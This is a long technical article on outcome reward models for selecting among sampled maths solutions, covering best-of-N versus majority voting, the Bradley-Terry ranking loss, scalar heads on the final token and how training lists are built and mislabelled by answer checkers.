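# Outcome reward models for mathematics trained with a listwise Bradley-Terry loss

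## Choosing among sampled solutions to a maths problem

An outcome reward model takes a maths problem and one complete written solution and returns a single number, the score. It is mainly used to choose among several solutions that a language model has written to the same problem. The reward model scores each solution, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Developers train the reward model only on whether each solution reaches the correct final answer, so nobody has to mark the working. They usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that has one output. In listwise training, each example holds several solutions to one problem, some correct and some incorrect. The loss, which training minimises, comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests.

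Selection helps because a language model rarely writes the same solution twice. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to a different method or an arithmetic error. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a solution that goes off course quickly becomes unrecoverable, since the model has no mechanism for correcting its own errors. A batch of solutions to a moderately difficult problem will therefore often contain both correct and incorrect ones. If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, eight independent attempts include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, but a correct one still has to be identified.

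### Best-of-N, majority voting and pass@N

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but the 16 multiples of 6 appear in both counts, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. The tempting mistake is to forget the overlap and answer 83. Suppose that a model writes eight solutions and a reward model scores them as follows (the numbers are invented):

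| Sample | Final answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | no | 0.4 |
| 2 | 67 | yes | 2.3 |
| 3 | 83 | no | −0.6 |
| 4 | 66 | no | 0.9 |
| 5 | 83 | no | 1.1 |
| 6 | 67 | yes | 1.7 |
| 7 | 83 | no | 0.2 |
| 8 | 16 | no | −2.0 |

Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer. In the example above, that is 83, which gets four of the eight votes but is wrong. Best-of-N returns the solution with the highest score, which is sample 2, and its answer is correct. Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of majority voting is called maj@N and the accuracy of best-of-N is called rm@N, where N is the number of samples. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, so it is an upper bound on the accuracy of any procedure that picks one of the samples.

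The table also shows a weakness of best-of-N, which is that the result depends only on which solution scores highest. If the reward model had given 2.4 to just one of the four solutions that end in 83, the selection would have failed, however well the model had scored the other seven.

Voting is the natural alternative to a reward model because it doesn't need one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for this purpose as self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A single solution, built from the most likely word at each step, was right on 56.5% of the problems, and the vote was right on 74.4%. They attributed the improvement to sound reasoning tending to converge on one answer while mistakes lead to different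 ones. Voting can thus succeed even when most samples are wrong, as in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered.

The argument for majority voting fails when many of the wrong answers are the same. If a model gives the wrong answer, 83, half the time and the correct answer, 67, a quarter of the time, voting becomes more likely to choose 83 as the number of samples, N, grows. Voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out proofs and other open-ended work.

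Wang and colleagues tried to improve the vote by weighting each solution by the probability the solver had assigned to it, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the plain count, because the probabilities were nearly equal across solutions. They took this as a sign that the language model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions, and thought this was why others had trained a separate model to do so.

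### Verifiers trained on final answers

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had done so a year earlier. They wrote GSM8K for the purpose, and first measured how well models of the GPT-3 family performed after ordinary training on worked solutions. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters (adjustable numbers), more than fifty thousand times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems.

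Their alternative had three stages. First, they trained a generator on the worked solutions for only two passes through the data, because longer training made its samples too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions from it for each of the roughly 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. Finally, they trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. The verifier gave a prediction after every token (word or word fragment), whereas later designs give one score for the whole text. At test time, the generator produced 100 new solutions per problem, and the one the verifier scored highest was used as the answer.

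With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain to a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so generating a hundred solutions with the small model takes more than three times as much computation as generating one solution of the same length with the large one, even before any scoring. According to figures that Wang and colleagues quote, the verifier raised accuracy at 175 billion parameters from about 35% to 55%.

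Three further results are relevant to later reward models of this type. On small training sets the verifier did not help, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to overfitting, with the verifier learning the correct answers to the training problems faster than it learned what good reasoning looks like. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. A larger pool contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones with very high scores, and best-of-N can select one of these because it takes the highest-scoring solution.

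### Outcome and process supervision

Labels based on the final answer are easy to produce, since a program can compare the answer with a reference. But a solution may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still be labelled correct in the training data. The alternative is to judge the steps of the solution.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind distinguished outcome supervision from process supervision, terms that are still in use. Outcome supervision labels a solution by its final result, while process supervision labels each step of the reasoning, including the last. A reward model trained with process supervision is called a process reward model. They compared the two approaches on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter solver that wrote 96 solutions per problem. To train the outcome reward model,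 they also sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, which gave about 680,000 automatic labels. For the process reward model, they paid people to find the first major mistake in a solution, and had 1,560 annotated solutions after cleaning the data.

| Way of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
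| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models beat the vote by a wide margin, and the difference between them is small. In this experiment the scores were used to weight a vote, which gave about one percentage point less error than taking the top-scored solution. The outcome reward model, trained without step labels, also cut the share of right answers with faulty working by more than half. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggested that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally to check it.

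They warned against reading too much into the near-tie between the two reward models. In grade-school arithmetic, a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so final-answer labels are close to step labels. The comparison is also limited because they started the process reward model from the trained outcome reward model, so the two were not independent. OpenAI later compared the two approaches on harder competition problems and found the process-supervised model much more reliable.

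Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the name "outcome reward model" also comes from the DeepMind paper. Some writers still use the term only for models that predict correctness at every token, as the first verifiers did, while others now apply it to any model trained to predict whether a solution is correct.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The verifiers described so far judged each solution by itself, as right or wrong. The ranking loss comes from experiments in which people could only say which of two things they preferred. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls that his interest began with taste tests. In an example from his 1952 paper with Milton Terry, two judges compare roast pork from pigs on different diets. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same model in 1929 while studying chess tournaments.

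The model gives every item a positive worth π, and sets the probability that item a beats item b at π_a / (π_a + π_b). Writing each worth as the exponential of a score, π = eʳ, turns this into

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of three gives 0.95, and a deficit of three gives 0.05. In the table of eight solutions, sample 2 has a score of 2.3 and sample 5 has a score of 1.1, so the probability that sample 2 beats sample 5 under the model is σ(1.2), or 0.77.

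The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the scores of all eight solutions would change none of the probabilities. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike the output of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, which was an estimated probability of being correct. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which only picks the solution with the highest score.

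The Bradley-Terry model also uses fewer parameters than a separate probability for each pair. Four items form six pairs, but the model has only three free parameters, since one of the four scores can be fixed at zero. It cannot represent a cycle in which a usually beats b, b beats c and c beats a. This does not matter for solutions to a maths problem, because a correct solution should always beat an incorrect one.

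### From human preferences to correct answers

Statisticians used the Bradley-Terry model to rank a fixed set of items from the results of their contests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a neural network that computes a score from the item itself, so it can score items nobody has compared. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. Training adjusted the network until the Bradley-Terry probabilities matched people's choices. The researchers compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

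OpenAI's researchers extended the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, people ranked four to nine responses to the same request, and the loss covered every pair in the ranking at once. Human rankings are noisy. For example, the people who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

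In mathematics, a reference answer can replace the human judge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company Alibaba, combined the two lines of work in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. They sampled six solutions per problem and labelled them by final answer, as Cobbe and colleagues had done, but trained with the InstructGPT ranking loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Their reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM, chose correct answers more often than majority voting on most of the benchmarks they tried. NVIDIA followed with AceMath-RM in December 2024.

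### The benchmarks

A handful of test sets recur in this literature:

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which some 1,000 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and MATH500 is a selection of 500 from its test portion.
- Minerva Math has 272 undergraduate questions in science and mathematics, taken from MIT course materials.
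- OlympiadBench has olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One year's two papers contain only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points.

In 2024 the largest Qwen2.5-Math solver, with one solution per problem, scored 95.9% on GSM8K and 85.9% on MATH, but 49.0% on OlympiadBench and 44.1% on Minerva Math. Most of these tests are far too easy for the leading models of 2026. Even with the 2024 solver, a selector could gain only about four points on GSM8K, so differences between selection methods appear mainly on the harder sets or with weaker solvers.

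## The scalar head on the final token

Qwen2.5-Math-RM and AceMath-RM are ordinary language models except in their last layer, where a small scalar head replaces the layer that predicts the next token. Each model returns a score instead of text.

### From text to score

The input is a chat transcript. In the example code that Alibaba's Qwen team publishes with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, it has three messages: an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, the problem as the user's message, and the solution as the assistant's reply. Solvers in the same family use the same layout, so the format is not new to the backbone. NVIDIA's model card, *AceMath 7B RM*, has nearly the same instruction, but asks the assistant to "check" the boxed answer. In an ordinary chat, the software would next add a marker that opens a new reply. Both examples omit it because the reward model doesn't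 generate a reply.

The software splits the transcript into tokens, and the backbone computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In a 7-billion-parameter (7B) Qwen2.5-Math model, each vector has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from other tokens, which is called attention.

A language model would now multiply the last token's vector by a large table of weights to get one number for each of the 152,064 entries in its vocabulary. Those numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. A reward model needs only one number. If h is the final token's vector after the last layer, the simplest head computes

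$$r = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b,$$

where w is a list of d weights, as long as h, and b is a constant. Take invented vectors with three entries, h = (0.5, −1, 2) and w = (1.2, 0.3, 0.9), and let b = 0.2. The score is then 0.6 − 0.3 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.3. The constant b cancels whenever one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley-Terry loss never changes it, and the standard classification code for Qwen2 models omits it.

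### Why the final token, and how software can miss it

Attention in these models is causal, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Without this restriction, a language model in training could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it. In a reward model, the restriction means that only the last position depends on the whole solution. In a solution that begins "50 + 33", the vector at "33" cannot reflect whether the solver goes on to subtract the 16 numbers that appear in both counts.

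The last token is normally part of the chat format's closing marker, so it is the same for every solution. Any difference between two final vectors must therefore come from the earlier text, through attention. The model card for Qwen's *WorldPM 72B*, a later reward model for general preferences, specifies that the score comes from the end-of-text token.

When software scores several solutions at once, it pads the shorter ones to the same length, so the last position in a row may hold padding instead of the solution's final token. Qwen's published code for its reward-model head, in the file *WorldPM-72B / modeling_qwen2_rm.py*, locates the final token by finding the first padding token in each row and stepping back one position. If the configuration defines no padding token, the code stops with an error for any batch of more than one text.

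Other mistakes raise no error but produce a plausible score from the wrong token. Some developers reuse the end token as the padding token, and the usage notes for *dream prm math 7b*, another maths reward model, recommend this. In Qwen's chat format, one marker closes every message, including the opening instruction. If that marker also served as padding, Qwen's code would take the score from the end of the instruction and give every solution to every problem the same score. Lambert's sample code in *Reward Modeling* counts the real tokens in a row and uses the count as the position. This works if the padding is on the right. With three padding tokens on the left and seven real tokens after them, it would return the vector of the fourth real token instead of the last.

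The configuration of Qwen2.5-Math-7B sets a limit of 4,096 tokens. If the software cuts a longer solution to fit, the final answer is lost and the score comes from an arbitrary token in the middle of the argument. If the solver runs out of tokens before finishing, or a user forgets the closing marker, the head likewise receives the vector of an ordinary word or digit, although it was trained on vectors from the end of complete transcripts. In the widely used serving library vLLM, the version of this head called *qwen2 rm* outputs a value for every token by default, and the user has to keep the last one. Scoring one solution alone and again in a padded batch is a simple check for padding errors, since the two scores should agree up to rounding.

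### One layer or two

AceMath-RM has the one-layer head, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *AceMath*. For Qwen2.5-Math-RM, Yang and colleagues used two linear layers. Qwen's code places a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$r = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here W₁ is a square matrix of weights that maps h to a new vector of the same length. Without the ReLU, the two layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. With the ReLU, the head can, for example, keep a feature from affecting the score until it passes a threshold, which a one-layer head can't do because it only takes a weighted sum of the features.

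It is unknown whether the second layer improves selection. Liu and colleagues varied the backbone, the choice of training solutions and the loss, but not the head. Comparing AceMath-RM with Qwen2.5-Math-RM would not isolate the second layer's effect, since the two also differ in backbone and training data. The second layer may make little difference, because the backbone below the head already has dozens of non-linear layers, and training can adjust them until one weighted sum is enough.

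Either head is far smaller than the layer it replaces. The sizes below follow from the published configuration, *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*.

| Part of a 7B model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer (removed) | 152,064 × 3,584 | 544,997,376 |
| One-layer head, without b | 3,584 | 3,584 |
| Two-layer head | 3,584² + 2 × 3,584 + 1 | 12,852,225 |
| Backbone | 28 layers and the input table | 7,070,619,136 |

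The complete language model has about 7.62 billion parameters, and replacing its output layer with a one-layer head makes it about 7% smaller. This matches the 7.07 billion listed on the AceMath-7B-RM card. The model shrinks because it has separate tables for input and output. Some smaller models use one table for both, and a reward model built from one of these must keep the table to process its input. The two-layer row is hypothetical at this size, because Qwen2.5-Math-RM is a 72B model. Its vectors have 8,192 numbers, so its head has about 67 million parameters.

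### Training and choosing the backbone

In the 7B AceMath-RM, the head accounts for about one parameter in two million, but developers normally train the whole backbone along with it. Pretraining shaped the vectors for predicting the next token, and at the end of a finished solution there is little left to predict. The final vector may contain some information about whether the algebra was right, but next-token prediction does little to make that information prominent. When the loss also adjusts the backbone, the earlier layers can learn to detect mistakes and pass that information to the last token.

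Liu and colleagues trained the 7B reward model on 8 NVIDIA H100 processors and the 72B model on 256. If they had frozen the backbone, they could have computed each final vector once and fitted the head on a single processor. They made two passes over the data, although Lambert describes a single pass as the most common practice because further passes risk overfitting.

The head has to learn its weights from scratch, but the backbone starts as a trained solver. Yang and colleagues started from their fine-tuned maths model, and Liu and colleagues from AceMath-Instruct, their own solver. Liu and colleagues also measured what the choice was worth by training the same reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The figures are best-of-8 accuracy in per cent, averaged over seven test sets:

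| Starting model | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-Instruct | 67.41 | 69.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 66.93 | 69.09 |

AceMath-Instruct gave the better reward model at both sizes, but by less than half a point. Its lead in selection was only about an eighth of its lead as a solver, which was nearly four points on the same seven subjects (67.17 against 63.29 at 7B, and 71.84 against 68.16 at 72B). Going from 7B to 72B mattered more, adding about two points with either starting model.

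Liu and colleagues averaged each result over 100 random draws of eight solutions to reduce the noise from the draw. They give only one figure per model, though, and two training runs from the same starting model could also differ by a few tenths of a point. The best sign that the gap is real is that it is almost the same at both sizes. Its cause is less certain, because the problems used to train the reward model came from the collection used to fine-tune AceMath-Instruct. Part of the advantage may therefore come from familiarity with those problems rather than greater mathematical ability.

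### The cost of a score

A reward model scores a solution in one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network, because it receives the finished text and can process all the tokens in parallel. A solver needs a separate pass for every token it writes, and each pass depends on the one before. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) contrasts single-pass scoring with generative verifiers, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict and so require a second round of generation.

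A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7B reward model needs about 14 trillion operations to score a 1,000-token solution in one pass. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) treats this as a small addition to the computation for generation, which in its analysis grows with the square of the solution's length. That analysis assumes that the solver reprocesses the whole text for every new token. Practical systems store the earlier results, so generation takes about as much arithmetic per token as scoring does with a model of the same size.

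A reward model as large as the solver therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic but adds much less to the waiting time. When AceMath-72B-RM is used to choose among solutions from the 7B AceMath-Instruct, a pairing Liu and colleagues tested, scoring the solutions takes about ten times as much arithmetic as writing them.

### Other ways of getting a score

The first verifiers made a prediction after every token, not just the last. Cobbe and colleagues compared this with a single prediction at the end of the solution. The per-token verifier learned more slowly at first, because unfinished solutions are harder and noisier to judge, but it ended up more accurate. The single-prediction verifier soon began to overfit. Their explanation was that predicting the outcome throughout the solution encourages a model to judge the reasoning, while a single prediction lets it memorise final answers.

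This result counts against the final-token design, but it may not carry over to AceMath-RM. Cobbe and colleagues had about 7,500 training problems and used a loss that classified each solution separately. AceMath-RM was trained on about 356,000 problems, which makes memorising the answers harder, and with a loss that compares solutions. The head Cobbe and colleagues used was also different, with only two parameters that rescaled and shifted a number from the existing output layer. They needed to keep that layer because they were still training the verifier to predict text.

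A scalar head on the final token does not show where a solution went wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-RM returns one number for the whole solution, and its training labels came from final answers. A user therefore cannot tell from the score which step was wrong, although Qwen advertises feedback on "the quality of reasoning and intermediate steps" in the model card.

A developer can also get a score without adding a head, by asking a language model whether a solution is correct and taking the probability of the token "yes". *dream prm math 7b* works in a similar way, with the preference for "+" over "−" as its score. The output layer computes one weighted sum of h for "+" and another for "−". The difference between them is (w₊ − w₋)·h, which is what a one-layer scalar head with weights w₊ − w₋ would compute. These weights come from pretraining, so they can give usable scores before any further training.

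The probability of a verifier's yes or no answer is more useful than the answer alone. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), a study of image generation, the score is this probability, with a minus sign if the answer is "no". Choosing images by this score gave 80.5% on a test of how well they matched their descriptions, against 74.7% without the probabilities. A plain yes or no leaves many candidates tied, as it would with solutions to a maths problem.

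Other designs save the cost of a second large model by reusing vectors that the solver has already computed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSelector*, kept an 8B solver, Qwen3-8B, frozen and trained only a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. The software divides the solver's reasoning into steps at the blank lines.
2. It takes the solver's vector for the last token of each step and passes the sequence of vectors to the small scorer.
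3. A two-layer head estimates the probability that each step is right, wrong or neither.
4. The score of the solution is the average probability of "right" over its steps.

The steps were not labelled individually. Each takes the label of the final answer, and the third category absorbs steps that this label fits badly, such as sound work before a mistake. On six sets of contest problems, choosing among 32 solutions, TrajSelector averaged 58.8% and AceMath-7B-RM 48.1%. TrajSelector had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on Qwen3-8B's own solutions, while AceMath-RM was trained on shorter solutions from 2024 models and had to score a kind of long reasoning absent from its training data.

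*HSRM* (2026) combines hidden vectors with a Bradley-Terry loss. The natural baselines are signals that take almost no extra compute, such as the probability the solver assigned to its own solution. The trained scorer beat the best of these signals in 12 of 16 combinations of solver and test set and tied it in two, with the best signal chosen separately for each combination. The lead could be small, as on MATH500 with a 1.7B solver, where it was 77.3% against 76.4%.

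### What a single score means

Unlike the probability of "yes", a Bradley-Terry score is not meant to estimate the chance that a single solution is correct, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Each training comparison uses solutions to the same problem, so adding a constant to all of a problem's scores would not change the loss, even if the constant differed between problems.

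Suppose a reward model scores a correct solution to one problem 6.0 and an incorrect one 5.1, while on another problem it scores the correct solution −3.0 and the incorrect one −3.9. The loss is the same for both problems because the gap is 0.9 in each, and best-of-N picks the correct solution both times. But a rule that accepts any solution scoring above zero would accept the incorrect solution to the first problem and reject the correct solution to the second. In Qwen's example code, a correct solution to a word problem about duck eggs is listed with a score of 3.75, but that score alone does not show whether the solution is correct.

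The difference between two scores determines the probability, under the model, that one answer is better than the other. On the WorldPM card, a careful answer to a request for sleep advice scores 0.63 and a careless one scores −1.64. The difference is 2.27, so the probability that the careful answer is better is σ(2.27), or 91%. Doubling both scores would raise this to 99%, so the loss constrains the scale of the scores but not their zero point. To decide whether to trust the best of eight solutions, a developer would first have to check on labelled problems how often solutions with a given score are correct, or train with a loss that ties each solution's score to its own label.

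## Building lists of correct and incorrect solutions

The Bradley-Terry loss only compares scores for solutions to the same problem, so each candidate list in the training data has one problem and a mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Language models write the solutions, and a program labels each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer. Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both chose six solutions per list.

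### Six samples per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-RM

Yang and colleagues first built such lists for an earlier reward model, Qwen2-Math-RM, from 206,000 English problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-RM they used 361,000 problems in English and 257,000 in Chinese, with six solutions to each, about 3.7 million in all. They also added solutions that run Python code for the calculations, so that the reward model could score both these and ordinary written reasoning.

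After labelling the solutions by final answer, they dropped every list in which all six had the same label, since it contains no correct-incorrect pair for a ranking loss to compare. This filter favours problems of medium difficulty. If a solver gets a problem right with probability p, six independent solutions include both correct and incorrect ones with probability 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶. That is 97% for p = 0.5 and 47% for p = 0.9, but only 6% for a very easy problem (p = 0.99) or a very hard one (p = 0.01).

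Yang and colleagues added solutions from intermediate versions of their solver and from models of other sizes to avoid overly simple data, get a better spread of difficulty, and even out the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions. Suppose the main solver gets an easy problem right 99% of the time and a smaller model gets it right 60% of the time. A list of three solutions from each has a 79% chance of containing both correct and incorrect solutions, compared with 6% for a list of six from the main solver. On hard problems, a larger model can supply an occasional correct solution. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the additions helped.

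### Fifty-six candidates per problem for AceMath-RM

Liu and colleagues began with 350,000 problems from the collection they had assembled to fine-tune AceMath-Instruct. The collection combines public datasets with new problems that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote by varying existing ones. They had already removed problems that overlapped heavily with the test sets.

The reference answers also came from GPT-4o-mini, so a solution is labeled "correct" if its answer matches GPT-4o-mini's. Liu and colleagues describe this model as weaker in mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. For 800,000 problems in the fine-tuning collection, they had confirmed that two GPT-4o-mini solutions and one from the Qwen model reached the same answer, but they don't specify whether the 350,000 problems came from this group. A wrong reference answer can reverse the labels of a whole list, because solutions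 that repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistake are labeled correct and sound ones are labeled incorrect.

Next, 14 language models each wrote four solutions to every problem, giving 56 per problem and nearly 20 million in total. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, a general chat model from 2023, to Qwen models with 72 billion parameters. Because their abilities differed so much, few problems should produce 56 solutions with the same label, and Liu and colleagues dropped those that did. For each remaining problem, they kept six solutions, balancing correct and incorrect ones. After some additions to vary the style, the final set had 356,000 problems.

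### Correct answers marked wrong

Liu and colleagues labelled the candidates with the evaluation toolkit that the Qwen team publishes alongside Qwen2.5-Math. It uses hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equal. Such rules can match 1/2 with 0.5, but they can't cover every way of writing an answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an acute angle. A rule-based checker marked the solver's answer of 45° wrong, although it equals the reference answer of π/4.

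Huang and colleagues also measured how often this happens, using solutions from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. Nearly every answer that the Qwen toolkit accepted was right, but it accepted only 95% of the right answers on MATH, 86% on a harder training set called Skywork-OR1, and 58% on a set of general science questions. Wrongful rejections may be less common in AceMath-RM's data than these figures suggest, because they found that such rejections are more frequent for stronger solvers, and most of the 14 solvers were weaker than the model they used.

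Even if the checker has a low error rate, a large share of the solutions it labels incorrect can be correct. Suppose solvers get a problem right 90% of the time and the checker rejects 5% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 solutions, it rejects all 100 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so 31% of the solutions labelled incorrect are correct. If solvers get the problem right half the time, the share is about 5%.

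*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the same effect with a different rule-based checker. The checker rejected 226,000 solutions by a 7B reasoning model, but two language models both judged 38.5% of them correct. A manual check of 200 such cases confirmed that all but one were correct. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in either the solution's answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting, such as missing spaces, and in notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

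Such errors harm a reward model more if they follow a pattern. When a correct solution enters a list as incorrect, training pushes its score down relative to the other correct solutions. If the rejections are random, these pushes roughly cancel over many lists, because two equally good solutions are equally likely to be rejected. But if the checker always rejects answers in degrees when the reference is in radians, the pushes add up, and the reward model learns to score radians higher. This could even raise its benchmark results, because Liu and colleagues also followed Qwen's evaluation set-up in testing, so a solution in the format that the checker accepts is more likely to count as correct.

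Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, draw a similar distinction in a survey of 58 studies, most of them about training solvers by reinforcement learning. Random checking errors mostly slow training, while errors that a solver can learn to trigger may make training collapse. They also report signs that many errors follow a pattern. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites, and whitespace and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a manual comparison in which two widely used checkers made more errors of both kinds than a third, Math-Verify, which can still fail on unusual formatting or problems with several answers.

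According to Gupta and Joshi, checking errors also tend to cluster on particular problems, which partly protects the candidate lists. If the reference answer has such an odd form that the checker rejects every correct solution, every solution in the list is labeled incorrect and the filter drops the list. The errors do harm when only some solvers write the answer in the reference's format, because the filter then keeps a list in which some correct solutions are labeled incorrect.

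### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The opposite label error occurs when mistakes cancel. When counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 3, a solver might round 100/3 up to 34 and 100/6 up to 17, although the true counts are 33 and 16. It then gets the right answer, 50 + 34 − 17 = 67. The method is still wrong, because for the numbers from 1 to 97 the same rounding gives 65, while the true count is 64.

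A checker that compares only the final answer, 67, labels this solution correct. Another solution might use the right counts but make an arithmetic error in the last line, writing 50 + 33 − 16 = 66, and be labeled incorrect. If both are in the same list, training pushes the lucky solution's score above that of the nearly sound one.

Finding solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning requires reading the whole argument. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) relied on human annotators because existing models had limited ability to find errors in reasoning steps. The annotators looked for solutions that skipped essential steps or misunderstood a theorem, a concept or the problem. They could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer, so any estimate of how common the problem is depends on which errors they considered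 minor. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first drafted a list of ways that flawed reasoning had led to correct answers, using 680 solutions to 170 problems. Human experts then judged each solution and revised the list.

Lucky answers are a particular risk in multiple-choice problems, because a solver that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Lucky answers also matter more on hard problems, where the solutions labelled correct include few sound ones.

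Every training comparison is between a solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, so the loss never trains the model to prefer a right answer reached by sound reasoning to one reached by luck. Yet Qwen claims that its reward model gives feedback on intermediate steps, and Yang and colleagues also present the model as a source of supervision beyond the final answer.

The score may still depend on the quality of the steps. The reward model isn't given the reference answer, so it has to estimate correctness from the text, and a faulty step is evidence that the answer is wrong. This may partly explain why DeepMind's outcome reward model agreed so well with human step labels. Yang and colleagues relied on this dependence when they prepared fine-tuning data, using the scores to choose among solutions with the same answer. A direct test would have people mark the reasoning in solutions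 with correct answers, then check whether solutions with sound reasoning score higher. Yang and colleagues report no such test, so the evidence supports only the claim that the steps can influence the score of the whole solution, which is weaker than Qwen's claim.

### Score-sorted sampling

The toolkit rejected some correct answers, so Liu and colleagues tried to keep these out of the training lists. They scored all the candidates with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and ranked the correct and incorrect ones separately. They then drew the training solutions at random from the 14 highest-scoring correct candidates and the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones. They chose the cut-off of 14 after preliminary experiments.

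If a sound solution that ends in 45° is labelled "incorrect", Qwen's reward model will probably score it too high for the bottom 14, so it won't enter a list. The same procedure may also remove some solutions labelled correct that reached the answer by luck, if their poor working receives low scores.

The cut-off matters only when more than 14 candidates have the same label. If 50 of the 56 solutions to an easy problem are correct and the toolkit wrongly rejects five of them, the incorrect group has 11 members, six wrong and five mislabelled, and all 11 stay eligible. If a harder problem has 20 correct solutions and the toolkit rejects two of them, the incorrect group has 38 members, and the two mislabelled ones will probably rank high enough to drop out. The method therefore protects least on easy problems, where mislabelled solutions make up the largest share of the incorrect group.

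Liu and colleagues compared score-sorted sampling with random draws from all the candidates. The 7B reward model reached an average best-of-8 accuracy of 67.41% with score-sorted sampling and 67.07% with random draws. The 0.34-point gain is small, smaller than the gain from changing the backbone, and is based on one trained model for each method. They attribute the gain to the removal of mislabelled solutions. That is plausible, but score-sorted sampling also widens the quality gap between the correct and incorrect solutions in a list, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Testing random draws from candidates with corrected labels would separate them.

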